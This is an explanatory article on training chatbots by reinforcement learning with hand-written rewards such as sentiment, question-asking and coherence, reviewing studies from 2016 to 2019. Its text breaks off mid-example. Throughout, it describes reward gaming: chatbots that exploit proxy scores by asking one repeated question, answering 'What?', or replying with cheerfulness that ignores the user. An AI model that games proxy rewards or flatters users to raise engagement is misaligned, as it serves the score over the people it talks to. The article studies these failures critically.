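# Training chatbots by reinforcement learning to be polite, positive and engaging

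## How a conversation is turned into a reward

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most modern chatbots run on a language model, a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Developers first train the network to imitate a large body of human writing. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical score for its behaviour and shifts towards behaviour that scored higher.

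To reward a chatbot for a conversation, developers need a way to score it. Since about 2016, some researchers have calculated the score from measurable features of the conversation, such as how positive the words sound, whether they insult anyone, whether the chatbot asks questions and stays on topic, and how long the person keeps chatting. Many later systems instead use a reward model, which is a second network trained on people's judgements to score replies. With both methods, developers hope that a higher score means a better conversation, but often it doesn't.

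### What imitation leaves out

Imitation training makes a network more likely to produce the replies people actually wrote. This teaches it grammar and a good deal about topics, but also favours stock phrases. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Among possible answers to "How old are you?", the network ranked "I don't know" first, with an average log-likelihood of −0.79 (closer to zero means more probable). "Twenty-five" was far down the list at −1.64.

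The phrase "I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the sentences in those subtitles, a large share for such varied material, while any specific answer is rare. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that dull replies resemble one another while interesting ones each differ in their own way, so probability concentrates on the dull ones. *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (2018) contrasts conversation with machine translation, where the source sentence largely determines what the output must mean. A remark in conversation has many acceptable replies, and the safest reply suits nearly any remark.

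It is less clear how much of this dullness comes from imitation itself, because some of it came from how researchers had configured their models. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020) found that reasonable baseline models gave "I don't know" a higher probability than the true reply for most prompts, but that tuning the training settings cut that share of prompts to under 5%.

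Imitation training can also lead to repetition, because it grades each turn on its own and ignores how that turn affects the rest of the conversation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016), two copies of an earlier model talked to each other, and one conversation ended with both repeating "See you later" indefinitely. Another problem is a mismatch between training and use that *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls exposure bias. During training the network always continues text written by a human, but in use it continues its own text, so small errors accumulate.

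*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces abusive replies to the training material, since online forums and film scripts contain plenty of insults and prejudice. The imitation objective treats an insult the same as any other sentence that appears equally often.

Ordinary neural network training can't directly optimize a score such as whether a reply contains a question mark. It relies on gradients, which measure how the score would change if each parameter moved a tiny amount, so the score must change smoothly. This one jumps between two values. Picking a word from the vocabulary is also an all-or-nothing step, and gradients can't pass through it. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because it needs only the score's value, not its gradient.

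### The basic vocabulary

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, 2022) lists the minimum parts of such a process: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that leads from one state to the next, and a reward function. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies these to text by treating the next word as the action. In the definitions below, $x$ is the conversation so far and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the words of the new reply.

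| Term | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ | Everything said up to this point |
| Action | $a_t = y_t$ | The next word |
| Policy | $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ | The probability of choosing that word in that state |
| Reward | $r_{t+1} = r(s_t, a_t)$ | The number that follows the choice |
| Discounted return | $R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$ | All later rewards added up, with distant ones counting for less |
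| KL divergence | $D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ | How far one set of probabilities has moved from another |

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. For a language model, "policy" and "model" mean the same thing, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes.

The definitions apply whether an action is a single vocabulary item or a whole reply, and researchers have used both. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), the policy chooses one of 20,000 vocabulary items at each step. Li, Monroe and colleagues treat a whole reply as a single action, which makes the number of possible actions infinite, and use only the last two turns as the state.

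The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Jaques and colleagues used 0.5, so a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes immediately, as a half after one step and as a quarter after two. For language models, developers often set $\gamma$ to 1 because the usual set-up gives no reward until the text is complete, according to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025). The reward is the number actually received, while the value of a state is an estimate of the return still to come from that state.

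*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the formula above for KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. Suppose the original language model gives "great" a probability of 0.1 as the next word and all other words together 0.9, and further training raises "great" to 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the trained policy from the original is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9)$, or about 0.51. The order matters, since swapping the two models gives about 0.37. Identical probabilities would give zero. Developers often subtract a multiple of the trained policy's divergence from the original, called a KL penalty, from the reward so that the policy stays close to fluent language.

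### One REINFORCE update

The simplest way to train a policy on such rewards is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The aim is to raise the expected reward. For a single choice in state $s$ that is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(a).$$

Its gradient is $\sum_a r(a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, this equals

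$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient acts only on the policy, and the reward enters as a plain number. This is why a count of question marks will do as a reward. The sum is also an average over the policy's own choices, so the program can estimate it by sampling. It draws an action $a$, observes the return $R$, and changes the parameters by

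$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the reward that the policy normally gets. If the return beats the baseline, the chosen action becomes more probable. If it falls short, the action becomes less probable. Subtracting $b$ leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and makes single samples less noisy. Ranzato and colleagues estimate the baseline with a small predictor. Another common method draws several replies to the same prompt and uses the mean reward of the others.

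In an invented example, a reply can open with "sorry", "great" or "okay", with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The program samples "sorry", and the finished reply earns a reward of 0.8. The baseline is 0.5, so the reply did 0.3 better than usual. The network computes the probabilities from a raw score for each word. If the update changes those scores directly with a step size of 1, the score for "sorry" rises by $0.3 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.24$, while the scores for "great" and "okay" fall by 0.09 and 0.15. The probability of "sorry" then rises from 0.20 to about 0.27. If the reply had earned only 0.2, that probability would have fallen to about 0.15. A real update spreads the change over all the network's parameters and uses far smaller steps.

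When the reward arrives only at the end of a reply, training uses that one number to adjust the probability of every word in the reply, including words that had nothing to do with the result. Saleh and colleagues identify this problem, known as credit assignment, as a weakness of training word by word. Averaging over many samples evens it out, but the method still needs a reasonable starting model. With 10,000 words to choose from, there are $10^{40}$ possible sequences of ten words, and almost none of them are sentences. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a random policy, so they started with a model already trained by imitation and gradually switched to reinforcement learning. Dialogue researchers also started with models trained by imitation.

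### Whose words the reward measures

The method can use any number as a reward, so the developer's main decision is what to measure. Jaques and colleagues computed 30 different rewards and sorted them by whose behaviour each one measures.

A bot-side reward depends on the chatbot's own words. One such reward, for asking questions, gives 0.5 if the reply contains a question word such as "what" or "why" and another 0.5 if it contains a question mark. Toxicity penalties are also bot-side. A toxicity classifier estimates how likely the reply is to be judged insulting, obscene, threatening or hateful, and this estimate counts against the total reward.

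A user-side reward depends on how the person reacts. One example counts strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's next message as laughter. These rewards are harder to raise because the chatbot controls only its half of the conversation. They also require a real person, a record of past chats or a simulated user.

An interaction reward compares the user's message with the chatbot's reply. To keep the chatbot on topic, Jaques and colleagues convert each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and reward the chatbot when the two vectors point in similar directions.

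A policy can exploit some classes of reward more easily than others. The one-word reply "What?" earns the full reward under the question rule, whatever the user has just said. Making a user laugh is harder, though a laugh does not prove that the conversation was good.

### Two replies to a bad day

Developers usually combine several scores into a weighted sum. Suppose a user writes "I had a bad day" and the policy has produced two candidates:

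- Reply A: "I'm sorry your day was bad. What happened?"
- Reply B: "You're wonderful and tomorrow will be amazing!"

The scores below are invented. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1 and the others from 0 to 1. The user has not answered yet, so there is no user-side reward.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the reply | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Toxicity (subtracted) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Question-asking | 1.0 | 0.0 |
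| Similarity to the user's message | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total with equal weights of 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.54 |

With equal weights Reply A wins. Its sentiment score suffers because it contains "sorry" and "bad", but the question and the echo of the user's words make up for that. Once sentiment carries a weight of 0.6, Reply B wins easily. The toxicity penalty has no influence on the outcome, because both replies are polite. In general, Reply A comes out ahead whenever

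$$w_{question} + 0.5\, w_{similarity} > 1.1\, w_{sentiment}.$$

If REINFORCE samples both replies and uses their mean reward as the baseline, the first set of weights makes A more probable and the second makes B more probable. Over thousands of updates, the two sets would produce noticeably different chatbots, one inquisitive and the other relentlessly cheerful. Choosing the weights therefore involves judging what makes a good reply. So does choosing the scale of each reward, because one that varies widely can outweigh the rest. For this reason, Saleh and colleagues standardised each reward, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before adding them up.

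### The score, the rating and the user's good

Each total in the table is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for a good conversation. Training raises the proxy, but may or may not improve other qualities. Ranzato and colleagues saw this when they trained models to write news headlines. They used BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of word overlap with a human-written headline. Imitation alone gave a BLEU score of 8.16. Training on BLEU raised it to 9.32, but training on ROUGE lowered it to 5.80, although both are meant to measure headline quality.

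A human rating is the score a person gives when asked about the quality of a reply or conversation, and it can differ completely from the proxy. Saleh and colleagues used REINFORCE to train one chatbot purely to ask questions, and it learned to repeat a single question. In a comparison of ten chatbots, people had the longest chats with this one but gave it the lowest total rating, 9.80 out of a possible 28. Developers often take chat length, a measure of engagement (how much people use a chatbot), as a sign of enjoyment, which would have been misleading in this case.

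The user's longer-term good is another separate matter. It covers whether the person ends up better informed, healthier or less lonely after weeks of use. Jaques and colleagues asked participants to rate quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy after at least six turns of chat. These are reasonable ways to judge a conversation, but they do not measure its later effect on the person. Someone might give top marks to a chatbot that praised a reckless plan, and finding out whether the praise did harm would require going back to that person later.

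## The first hand-written rewards, 2016 to 2019

Researchers first used rewards to correct the dull replies and endless loops of chatbots trained by imitation. In 2016 Li and colleagues chose three qualities that a good conversational turn should have, wrote a formula for each, and trained a chatbot to maximise their weighted sum. Other groups soon added sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, which they measured in the chatbot's words or in the user's. None of these groups trained or tested their chatbots with live users, so their results are weak evidence of how the chatbots would do in conversation with people.

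### Three scores for one turn

The first quality that Li and colleagues rewarded was ease of answering. A turn is easy to answer if the other speaker is unlikely to fall back on a dull reply. They compiled a list $S$ of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and used a fixed, imitation-trained model to compute how probable each one would be as an answer to the turn $a$:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{N_s} \log p(s \mid a)$$

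Here $N_S$ is the number of replies on the list and $N_s$ is the number of words in reply $s$. The reward is 0.69 if the model gives every word of the dull replies a probability of 0.5, and 3.00 if it gives every word a probability of 0.05.

Information flow is a penalty for repeating oneself. The network represents each turn as a vector $h$, and the score compares two consecutive turns by the same speaker:

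$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{p_i}, h_{p_{i+1}})$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, so exact repetition gets a reward of zero. A cosine of 0.3 gives a reward of 1.20. The reward grows without limit as the cosine approaches zero, so an abrupt change of subject gets a very high reward.

Semantic coherence measures whether the turn fits what came before. With $p_i$ and $q_i$ as the last two turns, it is

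$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a} \log p(a \mid q_i, p_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}} \log p_{backward}(q_i \mid a).$$

The first term is the ordinary probability of the reply. The second comes from a model trained in reverse, to guess the previous message from the reply. "I don't know" does well on the first term and badly on the second, because it could follow almost any message. Together the terms approximate mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. Li and colleagues included this score because a reply could otherwise earn a high reward while being ungrammatical or irrelevant, and they gave it half the weight:

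$$r = 0.25\, r_1 + 0.25\, r_2 + 0.5\, r_3$$

### Practising with a copy

Li and colleagues first trained their model to imitate about 80 million dialogue pairs from film subtitles. They then applied REINFORCE with mutual information as the only reward. Like Ranzato and colleagues, they switched gradually, at first rewarding only the end of each reply.

Li and colleagues introduced the full reward in the last stage, when two copies of the chatbot talked to each other. Opening lines such as "why?" are hard to continue, so they took 10 million subtitle lines and kept the 800,000 least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". The copies exchanged two turns at first and later up to five, with five candidate replies at each step. The simulations stopped at five turns because the number of possible conversations grows quickly, already reaching 3,125 by that point. Each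 update weighted every turn by the reward of the whole conversation, so a modest remark could become more probable if it led to a good exchange.

Li and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare the resulting chatbot with the one from the previous stage, which had been trained on mutual information alone. Three judges assessed each of 500 single replies and 200 simulated conversations.

| What the judges compared | Full reward better | Mutual information alone better | Tie |
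|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ease of answering a single reply | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Individual replies were no better overall, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, but they were easier to answer and the conversations were much better. The 72% comes from judges who read conversations between two copies of the same chatbot, which is the situation it was trained for. A person would probably break a repetitive loop by changing the subject or leaving, so the advantage might be smaller in a conversation with a human.

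The automatic tests overlap with the reward even more. One measured the length of simulated conversations, ending each when a speaker gave one of eight dull replies or reused more than 80% of the words in their previous turn. The reward had trained the chatbot to avoid both. Conversations lasted 2.68 turns on average after imitation, 3.40 after training on mutual information and 4.48 with the full reward.

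The chatbot also repeated itself in ways the repetition penalty didn't catch. In one simulation each copy cycled through "How old are you?", "Daniel." and "Twelve. What's your name?". Neither copy said the same thing twice in a row, so the penalty didn't apply, and the policy's state covered only the previous two turns, so it had no record of the earlier round. Li and colleagues also saw the chatbot drift to less relevant topics, and they attributed this to a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. They concluded that no hand-written formula could cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that ideally the system would "receive real rewards from humans".

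### The caller's mood as a cost

Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, tried to get closer to the user's own reaction. They worked on a spoken bus-information service, in which the program picks from prepared sentences until it can answer the caller's question. The usual reward for such a system is 20 for success, −10 for failure and −1 for each turn along the way. Shi and Yu replaced the −1, wherever the caller's behaviour gave some sign of mood, with

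$$r = -5P_{neg} - P_{neu} + 10P_{pos},$$

where the three values are the probabilities that the caller's mood is negative, neutral or positive.

Shi and Yu got these probabilities from a detector they trained on 517 caller turns from 50 recorded conversations. They had hand-labelled 254 turns as neutral, 253 as negative and only 10 as positive, because people rarely show delight at an automated service. Using the caller's voice, words and behaviour (such as interrupting the system) together, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.686. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases detected, and 1 is perfect.

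The reinforcement learning, however, used simulated callers, who had no voices. That left only the behavioural signs, which had reached 0.596 on their own. To give a simulated caller a mood, the program searched 1,918 recorded turns for one where the system had asked the same questions equally often. It found a match for only 36% of turns. Shi and Yu tried several ways of filling the gap:

| Reward | Task success after training |
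|---|---|
| Usual reward, no sentiment | 92.4% |
| Sentiment, with a random recorded turn where none matched | 93.8% |
| Sentiment, with −2.5 for a repeated question where none matched | 94.1% |
| The same, with a further −1 for interruptions | 94.3% |

The conversations also became shorter, and the system learned faster. After about 5,000 training iterations, the best version succeeded 60% of the time and the baseline 55%.

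It isn't clear that the caller's mood was responsible, because the version that filled the gaps with random moods already had most of the improvement. Since positive moods were rare, the sentiment score would usually lie between −1 and −5, which in practice made the penalty for each turn larger. A larger fixed penalty might have shortened the conversations just as well, but Shi and Yu didn't test one. They did find that the size of a penalty matters, since raising the penalty for repeated questions from 2.5 to 10 cut the success rate sharply.

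### Why sentiment needs a coherence score

An open-ended chatbot has no equivalent of a bus service's check on whether the caller got an answer. Because the sentiment classifier reads only the reply, a few upbeat phrases can earn a high score whatever the user has said, as with the cheerful reply to a bad day in the earlier example.

Lee, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation of Sentiment Controllable Chatbot*, measured this effect. Their reward for a reply $y$ to a message $x$ combined three scores:

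$$R = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N_y} \log P_{coh}(y \mid x) + \beta \cdot D(x, y) + (1 - \alpha - \beta) \cdot SC(y)$$

The likelihood score $\log P_{coh}$ comes from a separate dialogue model and is divided by the reply's length $N_y$. The pair score $D$ is another network's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the message and reply belong together. $SC$ is the sentiment classifier's score, also from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues trained the chatbot on 1.7 million Chinese message and reply pairs, using different weights for the three scores, and measured the outcome with retrained versions of the same three models. Higher is better in every column.

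| Weights (likelihood, pair, sentiment) | Likelihood score | Pair score | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −8.600 | 0.664 | 0.330 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −9.518 | 0.589 | 0.992 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | −8.813 | 0.587 | 0.778 |
| 0.8, 0, 0.2 | −8.419 | 0.588 | 0.658 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | −8.840 | 0.641 | 0.779 |

With sentiment as the only reward, the replies became almost perfectly positive, but both coherence scores, likelihood and pair, fell. Adding the likelihood score to the reward restored that score but left the pair score as low as before, even when likelihood had a weight of 0.8. The pair score recovered only when it was added to the reward too.

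Lee and colleagues used the last set of weights for their main experiments, which added posts from a Chinese online forum and 3.7 million pairs of English tweets. Thirty graduate students then rated the replies. The table puts their ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The first number in each cell is for imitation and the second is for reinforcement learning.

| Training data | Coherence | Positive sentiment | Grammar |
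|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese message pairs | 0.782, 0.777 | 0.583, 0.734 | 0.818, 0.822 |
| Chinese forum | 0.704, 0.712 | 0.637, 0.645 | 0.531, 0.746 |
| English tweets | 0.548, 0.346 | 0.161, 0.698 | 0.999, 0.925 |

On the Chinese data, the extra cheerfulness barely reduced coherence. On the English tweets, sentiment rose far more and coherence fell by over a third. The automatic pair score did not reflect this drop, and rose from 0.762 to 0.792 on the same task. A cruder method, which left the chatbot unchanged and swapped words such as "bad" for "good" in its finished replies, preserved more coherence (0.435).

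The English experiment had first appeared in *Scalable Sentiment for Sequence-to-sequence Chatbot Response with Performance Analysis* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2018), which described the automatic measures as well correlated with human evaluation. For coherence, the correlation across six chatbots was 0.728 with the likelihood score, but the same calculation with the published pair scores gives only about 0.39. A measure that ranks six chatbots fairly well can still give a misleading score to the one trained to maximise it.

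### Coherence as the absence of contradiction

Later researchers looked for better ways to score coherence, including the similarity between meaning vectors and a classifier that detects contradictions. Cui, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Online Dialogue Response Generation*, trained such a classifier on conversations in which people had marked contradictory replies. It was about 94% accurate on held-out examples.

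Their chatbot contradicted itself mainly when it had to build on its own earlier turns. When it continued conversations written by people, the classifier accepted 93.3% of its replies at the tenth turn. When the chatbot talked to itself, the figure was 21.9%. Cui and colleagues therefore used the classifier's score as a reward, with a KL penalty to keep the language fluent:

$$R = f_c(U, \hat{r}) - \beta\, KL(U)$$

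Here $f_c$ is the classifier's score for the reply $\hat{r}$ in the conversation $U$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They maximised the reward with proximal policy optimisation, a method developed from REINFORCE that limits how much each update can change the policy.

Training with this reward raised the share of replies that the classifier accepted. Generating 20 candidate replies and choosing the one with the highest score also gave a large improvement, without any reinforcement learning, and brought the tenth-turn figure to 86.4%. In both cases the same classifier guided the chatbot and graded it. Human raters had agreed with the classifier reasonably well (a correlation of 0.78), but they had rated only chatbots that were not trained against it.

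The classifier also measures coherence more narrowly than mutual information does, since it only checks whether a reply contradicts the conversation. "I don't know" rarely does, so a chatbot trained with no other reward could become dull again, although the KL penalty limits this.

### Rewarding the user's next feeling

Even a coherent and cheerful reply can be unwelcome, so in *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) rewarded the chatbot for how positive the user's next message was likely to be. They trained a sentiment classifier, which was about 91% accurate, and used it to label users' messages in recorded conversations. They then trained a second network to predict each label from only the two turns before the message. It was right about 71% of the time, and its score for a new reply became the reward.

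The chatbot learned from three public collections of conversations, one of which has people describing emotional experiences to a sympathetic listener. To keep its language readable, Shin and colleagues also trained it to imitate human replies during the reinforcement learning. They compared it with three other chatbots: one trained only to imitate, one that also learned to recognise the user's current emotion, and one whose reward was the sentiment of its own reply. For each version, three crowdworkers rated replies in 50 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5.

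| Training | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3.01 | 3.17 | 2.97 |
| Imitation and emotion recognition | 2.98 | 3.25 | 2.95 |
| Reward for the reply's own sentiment | 3.18 | 3.19 | 3.14 |
| Reward for the user's predicted sentiment | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.33 |
| Reply written by a person | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

The two rewards differed most in their effect on relevance. Rewarding the reply's own sentiment barely changed it, while rewarding the user's predicted sentiment raised it by about 0.4, without any separate coherence score. This is probably because the predictor takes the user's message into account, so a cheerful reply that doesn't fit the message gets a lower reward. One user described freezing when it was their turn on a roller coaster. The chatbot trained on its own sentiment answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!", while the one trained on the user's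 predicted sentiment answered, "Oh wow! I bet you were scared."

*CheerBots* (Jhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the prediction with a simulated person, a language model that wrote a reply to the chatbot. The reward was the change in pleasantness from the user's opening message to that reply. On the scale used, "afraid" is −0.12 and "joyful" is 0.85, so a change from afraid to joyful would earn 0.97. Training adjusted only the part of the chatbot that chose the emotion its next reply should express.

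The best version selected its replies from an existing collection. Training raised its empathy rating from 3.33 to 3.65, slightly above the 3.51 that raters gave to replies written by people. Training also made it favour a few emotions, such as joy, pride and caring, whereas it had previously used the full range fairly evenly. Its accuracy at picking the original human reply out of 100 candidates fell from 65% to 25%, because that reply often expressed an emotion it no longer chose. This drop doesn't necessarily mean its replies got worse, since the raters liked the new ones. But each rater read only a short exchange, and someone who talked to the chatbot every day might notice its narrow range of emotions.

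### What only live users could have shown

In all of these experiments the reward during training came from a formula, a classifier or a simulation. Shin and colleagues' predictor, for example, was trained on conversations between people. It was 71% accurate at predicting reactions to replies that people had written, but it may do worse on the unusual replies that a policy finds while searching for a higher score. Training involved no live users, whose next messages would have exposed such mistakes.

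The human ratings don't fill this gap, because the raters were onlookers. They could judge whether a reply to someone else's bad day seemed kind, but not whether it would have helped. They also saw little of each chatbot, often a single reply and never more than five turns. Li and colleagues noticed that their chatbot tended to end its turns with a question, which makes a short exchange livelier but could become wearing in a long one. These studies also couldn't measure engagement, because a simulated partner doesn't get bored and leave.

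Real users also do things that a copy of the chatbot may not, such as insulting it or trying to provoke it. None of these rewards penalised toxic replies; researchers began doing that in 2019. The weights were also untested. Li and colleagues gave coherence twice the weight of ease of answering, and Lee and colleagues gave sentiment slightly more weight than either of their coherence scores. To find out whether users agreed with those priorities, researchers needed people to talk to many different chatbots and rate the conversations.

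## Which features of a conversation match human ratings, 2018 to 2019

In 2019 two research groups asked people to chat with a range of chatbots and rate them, which made it possible to compare candidate rewards with users' opinions. Many of the candidates came from psychologists' studies of how people talk to each other, and several rose and fell with the ratings. But a feature that predicts ratings across ordinary chatbots may stop predicting them once training pushes it to an extreme, so these features may not be safe to reward.

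### What psychologists found in human conversation

*It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* (Huang, Yeomans and colleagues, 2017) tested whether asking questions makes people more likeable. The researchers paired 398 strangers for 15-minute text chats and privately told one person in each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. The partners rated how much they liked the questioners. Those told to ask many questions averaged 5.79 and those told to ask few averaged 5.31, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. A second experiment with 169 pairs found a smaller gap, 6.02 against 5.79.

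Coders sorted the questions from both experiments into types. Only follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the partner has said, predicted liking. People who asked more questions that switched to a new topic seemed less responsive to their partners.

Huang and colleagues also showed the second set of chats to 612 onlookers, who liked frequent questioners no better than anyone else. They preferred people who were asked many questions. Onlookers can therefore judge people in a conversation differently from participants, which is another reason to be cautious about the onlookers' ratings in the earlier chatbot studies.

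*Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior* reanalysed the data from a third study, of speed dates, and reached different conclusions, which the original researchers rejected. The two experiments don't depend on that study. *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* (2025) reports that an independent audit later found minor reporting errors in the work but confirmed its conclusions.

Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, applied the idea to chatbots and added others from psychology. They counted laughter because humour can create solidarity between speakers. They also measured how closely the chatbot's words matched the user's, because similar language styles predict stable relationships and cohesive groups. This similarity score also rises when the chatbot paraphrases the user, as counsellors do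 to show they have understood someone. The evidence for rewarding matched style is weaker than the experiments on questions, because getting on well may cause couples to talk alike.

### How each feature becomes a number

For sentiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used DeepMoji, a network that Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017), in *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations*, trained to predict which emoji accompanies a text. People add emojis to their own posts, so nobody has to label the training data by hand. *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2022) describes its layers. The first turns words into vectors, the next two read the text in both directions, and an attention layer gives some words more weight than others. A final softmax layer converts a raw score $z_k$ for each of 64 common emojis into a probability:

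$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{64} e^{z_j}}$$

The sentiment score is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

$$\text{sentiment} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} w_k\, p_k$$

The researchers chose the weights $w_k$ themselves, with higher values for more positive emojis. In an invented example with three emojis, a smile has a weight of 1, a blank face 0 and a crying face −1. If the network gives "The train was late again" probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the sentiment score is −0.5. The sum loses some information, since a text with probabilities of 0.5 for the smile and 0.5 for the crying face scores zero, the same as a neutral one.

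To measure similarity in meaning, the researchers used InferSent, a network that turns each message into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Its developers had trained it to tell whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the cosine of the angle between the user's vector $u$ and the chatbot's vector $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

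A good paraphrase scores close to 1, but a chatbot that copies the user's message word for word scores exactly 1.

The remaining features need only simple arithmetic or counting:

| Feature | Whose words | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional match | Both | Cosine between the two sets of 64 emoji probabilities |
| Sentiment change | User | Sentiment after the chatbot's reply minus sentiment before it |
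| Question score | Chatbot | Presence of question words, a question mark or both |
| Laughter | User | Number of times "ha" appears |
| Length | User | Number of words in the user's reply |

Counts of question marks or "ha" can be accurate without capturing what matters. Huang and colleagues counted questions by looking for question marks, and the results were almost identical to those of human coders. But a count of question marks doesn't distinguish follow-up questions from ones that change the subject, and a count of "ha" includes sarcastic laughs as well as real ones.

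### Predicting the ratings of twelve chatbots

Ghandeharioun and colleagues built twelve chatbots, one for each combination of three network designs and two sets of training data (film scripts and a Reddit forum for casual conversation), with and without extra training on emotion and meaning. Participants chatted with a chatbot for at least three turns, then rated its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales. The researchers collected 565 ratings, between 36 and 56 for each chatbot.

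They argue that live chat is necessary because single replies hide serious faults. One chatbot answered "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which seems reasonable on its own, but it kept apologising throughout the chat. When they asked other people to compare single replies from two chatbots, the judges agreed little more often than they would by chance.

The researchers then compared the 100 highest-rated live conversations with the 100 lowest-rated. In the better ones, users wrote more and sounded more positive, and the chatbot's replies were closer in meaning to what users had said. No single feature had to carry the prediction, however, because they combined them by linear regression:

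$$M_H = M_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i M_i$$

Here $M_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and the regression chooses the constant $M_0$ and the coefficients $\lambda_i$ that best reproduce people's quality ratings. To see whether the formula worked for a chatbot it had not been fitted to, the researchers used a leave-one-bot-out test:

1. They set one chatbot aside and fitted the coefficients to conversations with the other eleven.
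2. They had the remaining chatbot talk to itself in 100 conversations of ten turns each.
3. They computed the features of those conversations, applied the formula and averaged the results.
4. They repeated this for every chatbot and compared the twelve predictions with the twelve average human ratings.

The correlation was above 0.7 for quality and above 0.8 for empathy, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. None of the older automatic measures reached 0.5. A developer could therefore use self-play to roughly rank similar chatbots without paying anyone to talk to them.

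Twelve chatbots are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If it were exactly 0.7, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.9. The test is also easier than it looks, because the chatbots were trained on two different sets of data. Those trained on Reddit averaged 2.68 for quality, and those trained on film scripts averaged 2.26. Calculating from the published averages, a measure that only identified the training data would have a correlation of 0.83 with quality. Leaving out one chatbot doesn't remove this advantage, because five others with the same training data remain.

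All the chatbots were poor, with average quality ratings between 2.02 and 2.86 out of 7, so the regression only compared bad chatbots with slightly better ones. Its data included no good chatbots, and none trained to maximise any of the features.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad reward

A feature can predict ratings without causing them. People probably write longer messages because they are enjoying a conversation, but they can also write more because a confusing chatbot forces them to explain themselves. Other features predict ratings because they usually accompany something users value. A chatbot trained on such a feature alone may learn to produce it without the thing users value.

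In the following invented example, users care only about follow-up questions. A chatbot's rating is 2 plus 0.05 for each percentage point of its replies that contain a follow-up question. The developer doesn't know this and counts all questions. Chatbots A to E are ordinary. Chatbot F was rewarded for question marks and learned to ask "What's your favourite food?" in every reply.

| Chatbot | Replies with any question | Replies with a follow-up question | Rating |
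|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% | 2.2 |
| B | 20% | 12% | 2.6 |
| C | 30% | 14% | 2.7 |
| D | 40% | 22% | 3.1 |
| E | 50% | 24% | 3.2 |
| F | 100% | 0% | 2.0 |

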